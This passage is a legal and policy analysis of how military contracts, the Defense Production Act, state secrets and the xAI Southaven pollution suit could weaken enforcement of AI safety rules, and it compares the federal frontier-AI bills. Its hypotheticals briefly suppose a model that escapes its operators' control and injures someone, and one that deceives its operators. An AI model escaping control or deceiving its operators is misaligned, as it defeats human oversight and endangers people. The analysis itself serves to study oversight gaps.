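The February 18, 2026, order on the weedkiller glyphosate and elemental phosphorus, a glyphosate ingredient with military uses, went further. According to *Executive Order Prioritizes U.S. Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, the order finds phosphorus scarce and critical to national defense, which lets the agriculture secretary require companies to put certain contracts first. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, expressly confers the immunity in section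 707 and requires producers to comply. It also instructs the secretary not to issue any rule that would put a domestic producer's "corporate viability" at risk.

Bayer, the main domestic producer, had for years been fighting lawsuits from tens of thousands of people who blamed its glyphosate weedkiller, Roundup, for their cancer. The order doesn't obviously help with those lawsuits, because it can't grant more immunity than the statute does. Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026) reports that the immunity covers producers that comply with federal directives, and Bayer couldn't have been complying with a 2026 directive when it made earlier sales. For future sales, Bayer could argue that it was producing glyphosate under orders, but the plaintiffs could reply that no order had told it to leave a cancer warning off the label.

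A president could easily copy the glyphosate order for AI by declaring frontier models essential to defense, directing the labs to supply them and conferring the same immunity. An order only to supply a model wouldn't prevent a lab from sending California its incident reports, so it wouldn't excuse the lab from sending them. An order that also required secrecy probably would. Neither order would need a vote in Congress, which makes section 707 a more realistic protection for the labs than the preemption bills that have failed so far.

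### Indemnification and state secrets

The government can also leave a company's legal duties in place and pay for some of the damage, but the Defense Production Act doesn't provide for this. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two makers of Agent Orange, a defoliant used in Vietnam, for what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits. It held that section 707 of the act gives a company a legal defense but doesn't require the government to reimburse it for its losses.

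Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets defense agencies agree to cover a supplier's losses (indemnify it) from risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The head of the agency has to approve, and the indemnity covers only what insurance doesn't. It excludes losses caused by the bad faith or willful misconduct of the company's senior managers. In 1998 the Army agreed to indemnify the maker of its anthrax vaccine under this law.

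Indemnification doesn't stop victims from suing. The standard clause covers claims for death, injury and property damage, so it wouldn't cover a state fine for a missing report. It could still matter a great deal for safety, because the damages after an AI disaster could be far larger than any fine under SB 53, and a lab that knew the government would pay those damages would have less reason to be careful. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the labs' agreements with the Pentagon includes such a clause.

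The state secrets privilege lets the federal government keep evidence out of court when disclosing it would endanger national security. Only the government can invoke it, and the head of the department concerned has to consider the matter personally. A lab can ask the Pentagon to invoke it.

The modern state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force plane crash. The report, made public about half a century later, described poor maintenance and contained very little that looked secret. So the privilege also protects officials and contractors from embarrassment if judges accept the government's word.

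In 2010 a federal appeals court in California dismissed a lawsuit that accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries that tortured them. The government, which was not a defendant, had joined the case to invoke the state secrets privilege. But secrecy can also hurt contractors. In the dispute over the canceled A-12 attack plane, it prevented the two manufacturers from trying to prove that officials had withheld stealth technology they needed, so in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to award money to either side.

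### One model in two versions

Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations, three times the threshold in the California and New York laws, and sells it to the public. It then uses another 10²⁵ operations to adapt a copy for the Pentagon, which runs it on a classified network. Both states count the original training along with the later changes, so the copy, at 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, is also a frontier model. The copy escapes its operators' control and injures someone. The lab finds out on March 1, 2027, when nobody else is in danger. It must report the incident to New York by March 4 and to California by March 16, but it sends neither report.

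If the public version caused the injury, none of these routes helps the lab. The Pentagon contract covers a different copy, the lab was under no federal order to keep quiet, and the evidence isn't secret. The lab could owe up to $1 million in each state, the same as if it had never sold anything to the military.

If the Pentagon's version caused the injury, the answer depends on what the government wrote down beforehand:

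| Route | Does it excuse the missing report? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act exclusion | No. It has no effect on state law |
| California's federal-contract clause | Yes, in California, for whatever the contract forbids the lab to disclose |
| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | No. An injury from loss of control counts anyway |
| Constitutional limits on states | Probably not, unless the report would disclose classified information |
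| *Yearsley* and *Boyle* | No, unless the Pentagon validly ordered the lab not to report |
| Section 707 | Yes, if an order under the Defense Production Act required silence |
| Public Law 85-804 | No, but the government might pay the injured person's claim |
| State secrets privilege | No, but the state might be unable to prove its case |

Another reason New York's law might not apply is that it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A copy built in San Francisco for a classified network in Virginia might not meet that condition.

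Even under the Pentagon's version, the lab might have to send California a short report. The state's form requires little more than a date, a plain description and the reason the event qualifies. If the Pentagon didn't classify those facts and the contract didn't forbid disclosing them, the lab would have to send them. So the Pentagon could largely decide how much the lab must report by choosing what to classify.

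The case is harder when both versions share a flaw. The lab learns from the classified incident that the public model might escape control in the same way, but it has no incident involving the public model to report, because that model hasn't hurt anyone yet. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if the flaw is serious enough, the lab couldn't keep telling the public that it had seen no sign of the problem. An employee responsible for safety could report the danger to a federal authority, with protection from retaliation under California law, but giving the classified details to the state's attorney general could be a federal crime.

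## The Justice Department's intervention for xAI

An air pollution lawsuit is the most direct test so far of whether military use of a model can stop the enforcement of an ordinary law. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi to throw out the suit, which concerns the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centers, and gave the military's use of Grok as a reason. The department claimed that the president could leave the pollution rules unenforced and stop anyone else from enforcing them. It didn't claim that military work exempted xAI from the rules, which apply to anyone who builds a power plant.

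### The turbines at Southaven

xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the largest data centers in the world. Some developers of such sites now supply their own electricity because the grid can't grow fast enough, as Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, explains. In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI told the state's environmental regulator that it planned to run gas turbines there, and four days later the regulator replied that they needed no air permits. Its two-paragraph letter called them "mobile", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within 12 months.

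The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI had 18 turbines on the site by the end of August, each the size of a single-family home, and 27 by December, and that aerial photographs showed 33 in mid-April 2026. By June the NAACP was alleging 57, according to the Mississippi Free Press (2026), and by the end of July there were 69. The fleet more than doubled after the lawsuit began.

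The NAACP, which has members living less than a mile from the plant, calculated that 27 turbines could emit about 1,730 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area had reported 743 tons. The full fleet could emit more than 5,000 tons, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by Earthjustice, the environmental law group that represents the NAACP with the Southern Environmental Law Center. The turbine totals are maximums, so actual emissions are probably lower.

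Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards, and federal courts can enforce the plan once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a "stationary source" of pollution, such as a factory. xAI relied on the regulator's view that a turbine on a trailer isn't stationary. The NAACP replied that dozens of turbines powering one data center from one address are a power plant, even if they are on trailers. xAI did apply for a permit for a permanent set of turbines with better pollution controls, and the state granted it in March 2026. By the company's modeling, the permanent plant would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about a sixth of what the 33 temporary turbines could emit.

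The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, 60 days after giving the legally required notice. It brought a citizen suit, in which a statute allows private parties to enforce a public law. It asked for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation and an order stopping the turbines until xAI had permits. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case went on.

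A single violation lasting a year would cost xAI at most about $45 million, or 0.2% of the $20 billion it says it is investing in Southaven. An order to turn off the power would have been a much bigger threat to the company.

### What the Pentagon said about Grok

On June 15 xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and the Justice Department filed its own motion to dismiss. The department attached a letter from Governor Tate Reeves, who stressed the state's economy, and a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security".

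The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes Stanley describing Grok as one of only four proprietary models that could support national security work, and as one of just three suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. Accounts of the filing differ on whether he said three or four.

He also said that Grok Gov, the government version, had features that no other frontier model offered. His main example was Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which he said Grok, working through Palantir's Maven system, had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. It is hard to tell how much Grok added without knowing how fast the same forces would have worked with another model.

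The link between Grok's military use and the turbines is weaker. Stanley warned that limits on energy or spare computing capacity could keep the Pentagon from deploying, refining and upgrading Grok Gov, but in the passages the department quoted, he didn't say that the military's copy of Grok runs at Colossus 2. Models on Secret networks normally run on separate, specially approved computers, so turning off the turbines would probably have delayed later versions of Grok more than it disrupted the version in use.

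His numbers also make Grok look replaceable. If three models could do the most sensitive work, the Pentagon had two besides Grok, and it had narrowed its own choice by excluding Anthropic. In the same motion, the Justice Department cited a June 5 presidential memorandum that criticized earlier administrations for letting the military depend on single vendors. Still, switching from Claude took months, and an official might reasonably not want to repeat that process to replace Grok during a war.

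### The claimed right to end the case

The department told the court that these reasons did not determine whether it should dismiss the case, and that a judge had no business reviewing them. Its legal argument would have been the same without Grok:

1. The Clean Air Act lets the United States intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time".
2. A party that intervenes by right has the same status as an original party, so the United States would become a plaintiff alongside the NAACP.
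3. Under Rule 41 of the federal rules of civil procedure, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. xAI had filed neither.
4. The United States could therefore drop the entire case, including the NAACP's claims, even if the NAACP objected.

The last step is difficult because a plaintiff can normally give up only its own claims. The department compared its position to *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a suit that a whistleblower brought on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court held that the government could intervene in such a suit and have it dismissed, even after declining to take it over at the start.

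Coleman, an energy law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the comparison is weak for two reasons. The False Claims Act expressly lets the government dismiss a suit over the whistleblower's objection, and the Clean Air Act has no such clause. A whistleblower also doesn't need to have been harmed, whereas the NAACP has to show that the pollution hurts its members. It makes sense to let the government drop a claim that belongs to it, but the NAACP is suing over harm to its own members.

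To fill this gap, the department argued that the president's executive power under Article II of the Constitution includes deciding not to punish a violation. Because the penalties in a Clean Air Act suit go almost entirely to the Treasury, it said, the NAACP was trying to collect public fines that the president didn't want collected. The department quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, who complained in a 2000 dissent that such suits turn a private group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA". It asked the judge to read a right of dismissal into the statute to avoid the constitutional question, rather than to strike down citizen suits.

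### Why this was not the usual argument

The Clean Air Act already bars citizens from suing over a violation if the EPA or the state has sued over it and is "diligently prosecuting" the case. Courts have deferred to the government on this standard and don't require it to be as tough as the citizens would like. But a polluter protected by this rule still faces the government's lawsuit, and it usually has to agree to fix something.

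Neither the EPA nor Mississippi had sued xAI. The Justice Department told the court that no penalty or order against the turbines would serve the public interest, so it wanted nobody to enforce the law against xAI. It argued that if the government could end the NAACP's suit only by filing its own, the statute would force the president to prosecute someone he had chosen not to prosecute.

The government might have protected xAI more safely by negotiating with it. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Mississippi, held that a citizen suit against Dallas was moot because the EPA had brought the city into compliance after the suit began. An EPA agreement requiring modest pollution controls might have had a similar effect here, whereas the department's theory required nothing of xAI.

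The theory would apply equally to businesses outside AI and defense, such as a pig farm. The Environmental Protection Network's *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits* warns that it could spread to suits under the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and many other laws. The department did accept some limits, saying that suits that compensate the plaintiff, such as a claim for back pay after job discrimination, generally raise no such problem.

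### The rulings of autumn 2026

Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the government's motion by mid-September. On September 18 the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, treating her silence as a "constructive denial", according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). It also asked the appeals court to pause the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI told the same court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. The Fifth Circuit refused the pause because Brown had not yet ruled, so it did not consider the merits of the security argument.

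Brown ruled on October 19 that the United States could join the case but not end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government dismiss a citizen suit on its own, and wrote that she didn't share its constitutional doubts. She reasoned that the EPA's role as a primary enforcer doesn't give the federal government complete control over every Clean Air Act case. Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state officials choose not to enforce the law, according to Katherine Lin (2026) in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. Brown also called the September appeal premature and gave the government until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part.

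The government responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Brown had just answered that question in her October 19 order. The claim may still be useful to the government, since a formal judgment would probably be easier to appeal than the order.

On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She also held that citizen suits are constitutional, because plaintiffs who sue in their own name over harm to themselves don't use the government's executive power. The state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that view did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi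 gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

Brown hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law, but she has rejected its best argument for not having permits. A judge setting penalties might still be more sympathetic to a company that did what its state regulator said it could.

The government may do better on appeal. In a 2024 Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges signed a dissent expressing concern that citizen suits usurp the executive's power to prosecute. Seven judges disagreed, partly because the federal government supported that suit. The government opposes the suit against xAI, so those seven would have to decide how much its support had mattered to them.

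### The turbines during the lawsuit

The court had scheduled a hearing on the preliminary injunction for August 24. As of late November, the case updates on Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* listed no decision on the injunction and nothing later than the October 30 ruling. No new appeal appears to have been reported by early December.

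Mississippi has meanwhile helped xAI keep its power supply. The 12 months in the regulator's letter ran out in the summer, but the permanent turbines were late, so the state let xAI run some of the temporary ones for another five months. On July 31 the company, now called SpaceXAI, agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said the removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, Engadget). In November the state's permit board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

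Temporary turbines therefore seem to have run throughout the dispute, and they may be gone before a court decides whether they were legal. xAI could still owe penalties for running them, but it would have had its electricity when it needed it. It isn't clear how much the Justice Department contributed to this. Brown took four months to rule on the department's motion, but slightly longer to rule on xAI's, which she would have had to consider anyway.

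Stanley's statement could matter more if Brown does rule on the injunction. To get one, the NAACP must show that it is likely to win, that its members face irreparable harm, that this harm outweighs the harm to xAI, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In the leading case on this test, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), lower courts had restricted the Navy's sonar training off California to protect whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions mainly because the Navy's need to train outweighed the possible harm to the animals.

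xAI has a harder case to make than the Navy did. The Navy was running its own exercises, while xAI is running a power plant for a mostly commercial data center, and the people at risk live next door. But a judge who believed Stanley could let the turbines run and settle for fines later. That would be a softened penalty, which courts can grant under ordinary law without accepting that the president controls citizen suits.

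### Why the government helped xAI

Officials emphasized the military's use of Grok, but they had other reasons. The most obvious is Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million helping to elect President Trump in 2024 and then led the administration's cost-cutting drive, though the two men fell out publicly for a time in 2025. Laura Thoms, the enforcement director at Earthjustice, who represents the other side, called the June motion "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies". No public document shows that Musk asked for help. Still, political friendship would explain why the administration defended xAI in court while punishing Anthropic, whose model had also served the military. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms, which xAI had accepted, would also explain it.

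The administration also wants data centers built, whoever owns them. Its motion cited Trump's orders on expanding energy infrastructure and on American dominance in AI, along with an EPA initiative to support the industry. *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026) led with this policy. Coleman places the motion in a history of presidents from both parties who used their discretion to speed up projects they liked and block those they didn't. He points out that blocking is much easier, because a big project needs dozens of approvals and any one official or court can stop it. On this account, the Justice Department was trying to remove an obstacle for an industry it favors, and Grok's targeting work made the intervention easier to defend.

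The state regulator's opinion explains much of what Mississippi did. The regulator wrote the letter only two weeks after xAI won its first Pentagon award and long before the June filing, and its stated reasons were trailers and a time limit. Mississippi wanted the investment and would probably have treated a car company the same way. It has also enforced some rules against xAI. In November, its regulators set out penalties for starting construction at Southaven without water permits, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). The company had told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the planned investment.

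The letter explains less about the federal government. If officials had simply agreed with the regulator, one would expect them to defend its reading of the rules, but the Justice Department reported the state's conclusion without arguing that it was right. Earthjustice says the EPA itself had ruled that turbines like these need permits before they can run. If so, federal lawyers had good reason to avoid the question and argue about presidential power instead.

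Some of them may also have wanted to win that argument for its own sake. Scalia and others had doubted for decades that private groups should be able to collect public fines, but the government had rarely had a good case in which to argue this. A suit that threatened a wartime contractor's power supply was unusually promising, and a victory would have strengthened the president's control over citizen suits against every polluter. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, calls the changes the department sought "seismic".

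If xAI had the same owner and turbines but no military customers, it would probably still have received some federal help. That help is less likely to have included an attempt to end the case outright, because only a military supplier can get a Pentagon official to swear that a lawsuit endangers the country. The sworn statement made an aggressive motion easier to defend in public, even though the legal argument did not rely on it and the judge was not persuaded. The NAACP could continue its case only because the Clean Air Act allows citizen suits, which the AI safety laws of California and New York do not.

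## What protection would do to the enforcement of AI safety rules

A breach of an AI safety rule is harder to see than the turbines at Southaven, which anyone could count from the air, and under the state laws only officials can act on it. They have to detect the breach, decide to act, impose a sanction and defend it against a challenge. A lab's work for the military could make each step less likely to succeed. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances at the four steps, so modest reductions at each would combine into a large one.

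### Four stages of enforcement

Suppose a lab that supplies the Pentagon releases a model without first finishing the safety tests a rule requires. Outsiders can't tell from the release whether the lab ran the tests. They could demand the records, or a worried employee could alert them. Both become harder if the important evidence comes from a classified network, since an investigator without a security clearance can't read it and an employee who passes it on may be committing a crime. The lab may not have the evidence either. Anthropic couldn't see what users asked Claude to do on military systems, so if Claude had behaved dangerously there, the company would have depended on the Pentagon to tell it. It is unclear how often secrecy would hide a breach.

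An official who finds a breach has to decide whether punishing it would do more harm than good. If the Pentagon warns that troops depend on the model, a civilian regulator can't easily check, and the people best placed to advise want to keep using it. So even an honest regulator under no pressure might defer. AI regulators are too new to have a record, but the 1956 AT&T antitrust settlement followed a plea from the defense secretary.

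The evidence is strongest on sanctions. Officials hesitate to use a punishment that would also hurt the government. The Air Force, for example, suspended Boeing's rocket units but waived the suspension for launches that nobody else could do. An order to halt or withdraw an AI model would raise the same problem if the Pentagon used the model. A regulator might then prefer a fine or a promise to improve, and a lab that foresees this has less reason to fear the order.

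If officials order a halt, the lab can challenge it. An ordinary company would face the government's lawyers, but a protected one might have them on its side, as xAI did when the Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's suit. That attempt has failed so far. The department could more easily help a lab in a case brought by a federal regulator, because it represents most federal agencies in court and could settle on easy terms. A state attorney general has separate lawyers, but they would still have to answer a sworn statement from the Pentagon.

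The figures below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They compare a lab the government could do without with one the military relies on.

| Stage | Ordinary lab | Essential supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Officials detect the breach | 90% | 70% |
| They decide to act | 80% | 40% |
| They order a halt and not a lighter penalty | 85% | 30% |
| The order survives a challenge | 80% | 60% |
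| All four happen | 49% | 5% |

The chance of a halt falls about tenfold, although the chance of success at any one stage falls by no more than about two-thirds. An observer who looked only at detection, or only at the courts, would see a system that still mostly worked.

### When breaking the rule pays

Whether a tenfold drop changes a lab's behavior depends on the money involved. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing the model early earns the lab an extra $300 million by beating a competitor to market, and that a forced halt would cost it $2 billion.

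At a 50% chance of a halt, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $1 billion, far more than the $300 million gain, so the lab does better by finishing the tests. If the chance falls to 5% because the military needs the model, the expected cost falls to $100 million, and the lab gains $200 million on average by breaking the rule. The break-even point is a 15% chance, the $300 million gain divided by the $2 billion cost of a halt.

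If the only penalty were a fine of about $1 million, like California's maximum for one violation, the lab would profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be fined. Cutting the chance of that fine from 50% to 5% saves the lab $450,000 on average. Cutting the chance of a halt by the same amount is worth $200 million, because a lab that would otherwise have complied can now profit from breaking the rule.

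Protection matters most for rules enforced by halting or withdrawing a model. It has little effect on the financial incentives under current state laws. If Congress passed a stronger law that let officials block models, being indispensable to the Pentagon would become very valuable to a lab.

Fines that grow with time fall in between. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). At the maximum rate for one violation, the expected fine would equal the lab's $300 million gain after 300 days if the lab were certain to pay, and after 600 days if it had a 50% chance of paying. The penalty for defying an emergency order was $10 million a day, which would equal the gain after 30 days, but a lab would pay it only if somebody had issued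 the order.

In this example, where the lab gains $300 million by breaking the rule, cutting the chance of a halt from 50% to 5% changes its best choice only if a halt costs between $600 million and $6 billion. Below that range the lab would break the rule even without protection, and above it the lab would comply even with protection. Under the July bill, a provisional order would have expired after 45 days. If stopping sales for 45 days cost the lab only $500 million, even a 50% chance of a halt would not have deterred it.

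Real labs don't decide exactly this way. Their managers may care about safety, or may fear losing $2 billion much more than a simple average implies. But a lab that is sure its competitors are protected may still feel pressure to release early.

### Who could block a model under the federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had been circulating a fourth proposal among legislators until Politico published it in October.

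| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who could block one | State AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Commerce | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Commerce, by refusing approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the labs | The commerce secretary | Stronger ones survive |
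| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Overridden |

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June, divided enforcement awkwardly in its July version. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could have sought the daily fines, so a state could have acted if the federal government did not. But only the commerce secretary could have suspended a model, and suspension would have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have had to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would only have had to consider an order. Protection would therefore do the most damage to suspensions, because they depended on a single official.

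That version also favored the military, though it contained no waiver. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of "catastrophic risk", and the secretary could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce therefore couldn't have suspended a model over a danger from the Pentagon's lawful use of it. The lab's public model would still have been covered.

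Evaluators were to judge whether a lab had reduced a model's risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them. A lab could also have counted the model's value to national defense as a benefit, which would have made a given risk easier to accept. Two labs with equally dangerous models might then have received different verdicts because one had a military customer, without any official having to sign anything.

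Trahan's November revision would no longer override stronger state laws. That answers one complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that Brad Carson runs. The group objected that the July bill would end state rules at once, while the market of private evaluators meant to replace them would take years to set up. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it would set no binding federal safety standards. If the revision keeps the July bill's division of powers, halts would still have a single enforcer.

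Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a lab could release an advanced model. If regulators did nothing, the model would stay off the market, whereas under an emergency power their inaction lets it run. Protecting a lab would therefore take a deliberate approval, which would leave a record. The military also can't yet depend on an unreleased model, though its officials may be impatient for it. The danger is that approvals for favored labs become routine while a lab in Anthropic's position waits.

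The administration already runs something close to a licensing system, but it hasn't published the rules. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models the framework covers is unknown. So outsiders can't tell whether a military supplier gets an easier review.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before the labs used them internally or released them. This would help most with detection, because government employees can get clearances and might see the classified version of a model as well as the public one. But the evaluators would report to the same administration that buys the models. Most of the bill would also take 18 months to start, while the commerce secretary's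 emergency power would begin almost immediately. During those 18 months, the main new federal tool would be that emergency power, which protection weakens most.

Anthropic's draft would make enforcement harder still. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model. If the Pentagon were one of the users, the Justice Department could submit a statement like the one it obtained for Grok. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending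 a model over catastrophic risk.

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge to review government action against AI labs. The administration had pulled Anthropic's two best models off the market in June and excluded the company from the Pentagon, and a court that owes the government no deference would make such actions harder when the motive is political. The court would also make it harder to stop a lab that the administration likes, but only if Commerce filed a petition against that lab, which it might not do. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

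### Waivers, private suits and conflicts of interest

Hashim and colleagues' comparison, Hashim's account of Anthropic's draft, and the summary of the July FRONTIER Act don't mention a waiver that the military could request or a right for private groups to sue. The final texts could still include a waiver, since the Pentagon usually comments on a bill before Congress passes it and an exemption is easy to add late. Private groups probably couldn't have collected penalties under the July bill, because the summary lists only the federal and state attorneys general as enforcers.

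The SAFE AI Act comes closest to private enforcement. Its draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and this kind of liability normally lets the injured person sue. A hospital whose network was damaged by an escaped model could then sue without needing federal officials to agree. But a suit helps only after the damage, and a lab could still try the defenses available to contractors. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, stresses civil penalties and emergency powers instead.

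The Commerce Department is a reasonable choice of regulator if the worry is a conflict of interest, because it buys little compared with the Pentagon. But it also has the job of promoting American industry, and the president can fire its secretary at will. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would also have appointed the new under secretary for AI security, who would have written the detailed rules.

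Another bipartisan bill, backed by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would create a clearer conflict of interest. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department buys AI for its border and immigration enforcement, so it would sometimes have to decide whether to shut down a supplier's model.

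The closest overlap today is in the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs its Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which have been customers of the labs since at least 2024. If an auditor found a serious flaw in a model those agencies use every day, he would have to weigh the public's interest against his agencies' convenience. The arrangement also has an advantage, because his staff can read any classified evidence.

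### Remedies and what they would cost

The most direct remedy is to keep several cleared suppliers running on the Pentagon's networks, so that it never depends on any one lab. Three more awards the size of those in 2025 would cost at most $300 million a year, or about 0.03% of the Pentagon's budget. Switching suppliers quickly is harder. Replacing Claude took about seven months, while a final order under the July FRONTIER Act would have lasted 90 days unless Commerce renewed it. The Pentagon would have had no substitute for the entire order unless other models were already doing the same work. More suppliers also mean more copies of powerful models on secret networks, and more people who could steal one. Adding suppliers also would not counter a law that protects the whole industry.

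Congress could also give enforcement to a regulator that buys nothing from the labs. State attorneys general and the European Commission mostly fit this description. At the federal level this would help less than it seems to, because the Justice Department didn't need Grok for its own work and still went to court for xAI. The regulator's independence depends on whether the president can overrule it. An agency that the president couldn't easily overrule would be better insulated from the Pentagon, but it might also misjudge a real military need, and halting a model during a war could get people killed.

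That risk is the best argument for allowing waivers, if officials must record them and report them to Congress. Under the Clean Air Act, the president can exempt a federal facility for a year at a time if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest", and must report the exemptions to Congress every January. An AI law could copy the time limit and the reporting requirement. The July FRONTIER Act would have given Congress a copy of each order to stop a model, but not of each decision to let one run. Requiring the secretary to explain every refusal to stop a model after an evaluator's referral would fix that with little extra work.

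Written waivers can become a formality, however. Another clause of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt companies from limits on toxic pollution when the technology to comply isn't available and national security favors an exemption. In April 2025 President Trump used it to give dozens of coal plants two more years to meet a mercury rule. The Pentagon's certifications of overpriced weapons under the Nunn–McCurdy law show a similar risk. Opponents can at least attack a waiver that Congress can read, but written waivers also give officials a legitimate way to exempt companies, which they might not otherwise have had.

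Limiting any waiver to the government's version of a model would preserve most of the deterrent. In the invented example, suppose the government provides 5% of the lab's revenue and the order exempts only the government's version. The halt would cost the lab about $1.9 billion. The military would lose nothing, so the Pentagon would have much less reason to intervene, and the chance of a halt might stay near 50%. The expected cost would then be $950 million, more than three times the gain from releasing early. Even if the chance fell to 20%, the lab would do better to comply.

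This looks like the best remedy, but the two versions come from the same original training and probably share the flaw that worried the regulator. The military would then keep running a model that officials thought too dangerous for the public. Sometimes that is sensible, because a closed network with trained users is safer than the open internet, but not if the danger is that the model deceives its operators. The lab could also argue that it can't afford to maintain the military version without its commercial income, much as Stanley argued that a shortage of electricity in Southaven could delay upgrades to Grok.

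Citizen suits address a different weakness, which is that officials may not want to act. They would be hard to add to AI safety rules. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the credit bureau TransUnion, that people can't sue in federal court over a legal violation unless it concretely harmed them. The NAACP's members breathe the air near the turbines, but a missing safety report harms nobody in particular. State courts don't have to follow the Supreme Court's rule, and California already lets workers sue employers for labor-law penalties on the state's behalf, so a state could probably make citizen suits work for AI safety rules.

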